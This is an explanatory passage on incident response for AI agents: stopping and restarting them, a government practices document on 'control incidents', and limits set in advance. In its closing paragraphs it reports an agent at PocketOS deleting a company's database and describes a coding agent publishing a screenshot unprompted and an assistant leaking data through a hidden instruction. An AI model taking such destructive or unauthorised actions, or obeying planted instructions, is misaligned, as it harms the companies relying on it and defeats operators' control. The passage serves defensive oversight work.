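When companies shut down an AI tool, they can easily forget to revoke its access tokens. In the Vercel breach, shutting down Context.ai's servers did not disable the tokens already stolen. A sudden stop can also leave a job half done. If an assistant is stopped after sending 40 of 100 meeting invitations, someone needs a record of which 40 were sent before restarting it, or some people will get two.

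*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but suggest that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. They recommend testing the monitoring systems, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking and strengthening an agent's containment before the agent resumes work.

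Their definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A coding agent that publishes a screenshot on its own would probably count, while an assistant that leaks data because of a hidden instruction would not. A company using agents should record both kinds of incident, because it may have to stop the agent before it knows which has happened.

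The person on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking the department that depends on it, because that department may put its deadline first. Restarting the agent can require approval from more people, such as the project's owner and someone from security. The company also needs to practise stopping the agent halfway through a real job, because it can't otherwise know whether the control works or how long it takes.

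Even staff who have practised stopping an agent will sometimes be too slow. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, and nobody can read an alert and act on it that quickly. Stop controls are most useful against harm that builds up, such as a run of wrong emails. To prevent damage from a single fast action, a company needs limits set in advance, such as restricted permissions or a delay before a deletion takes effect.
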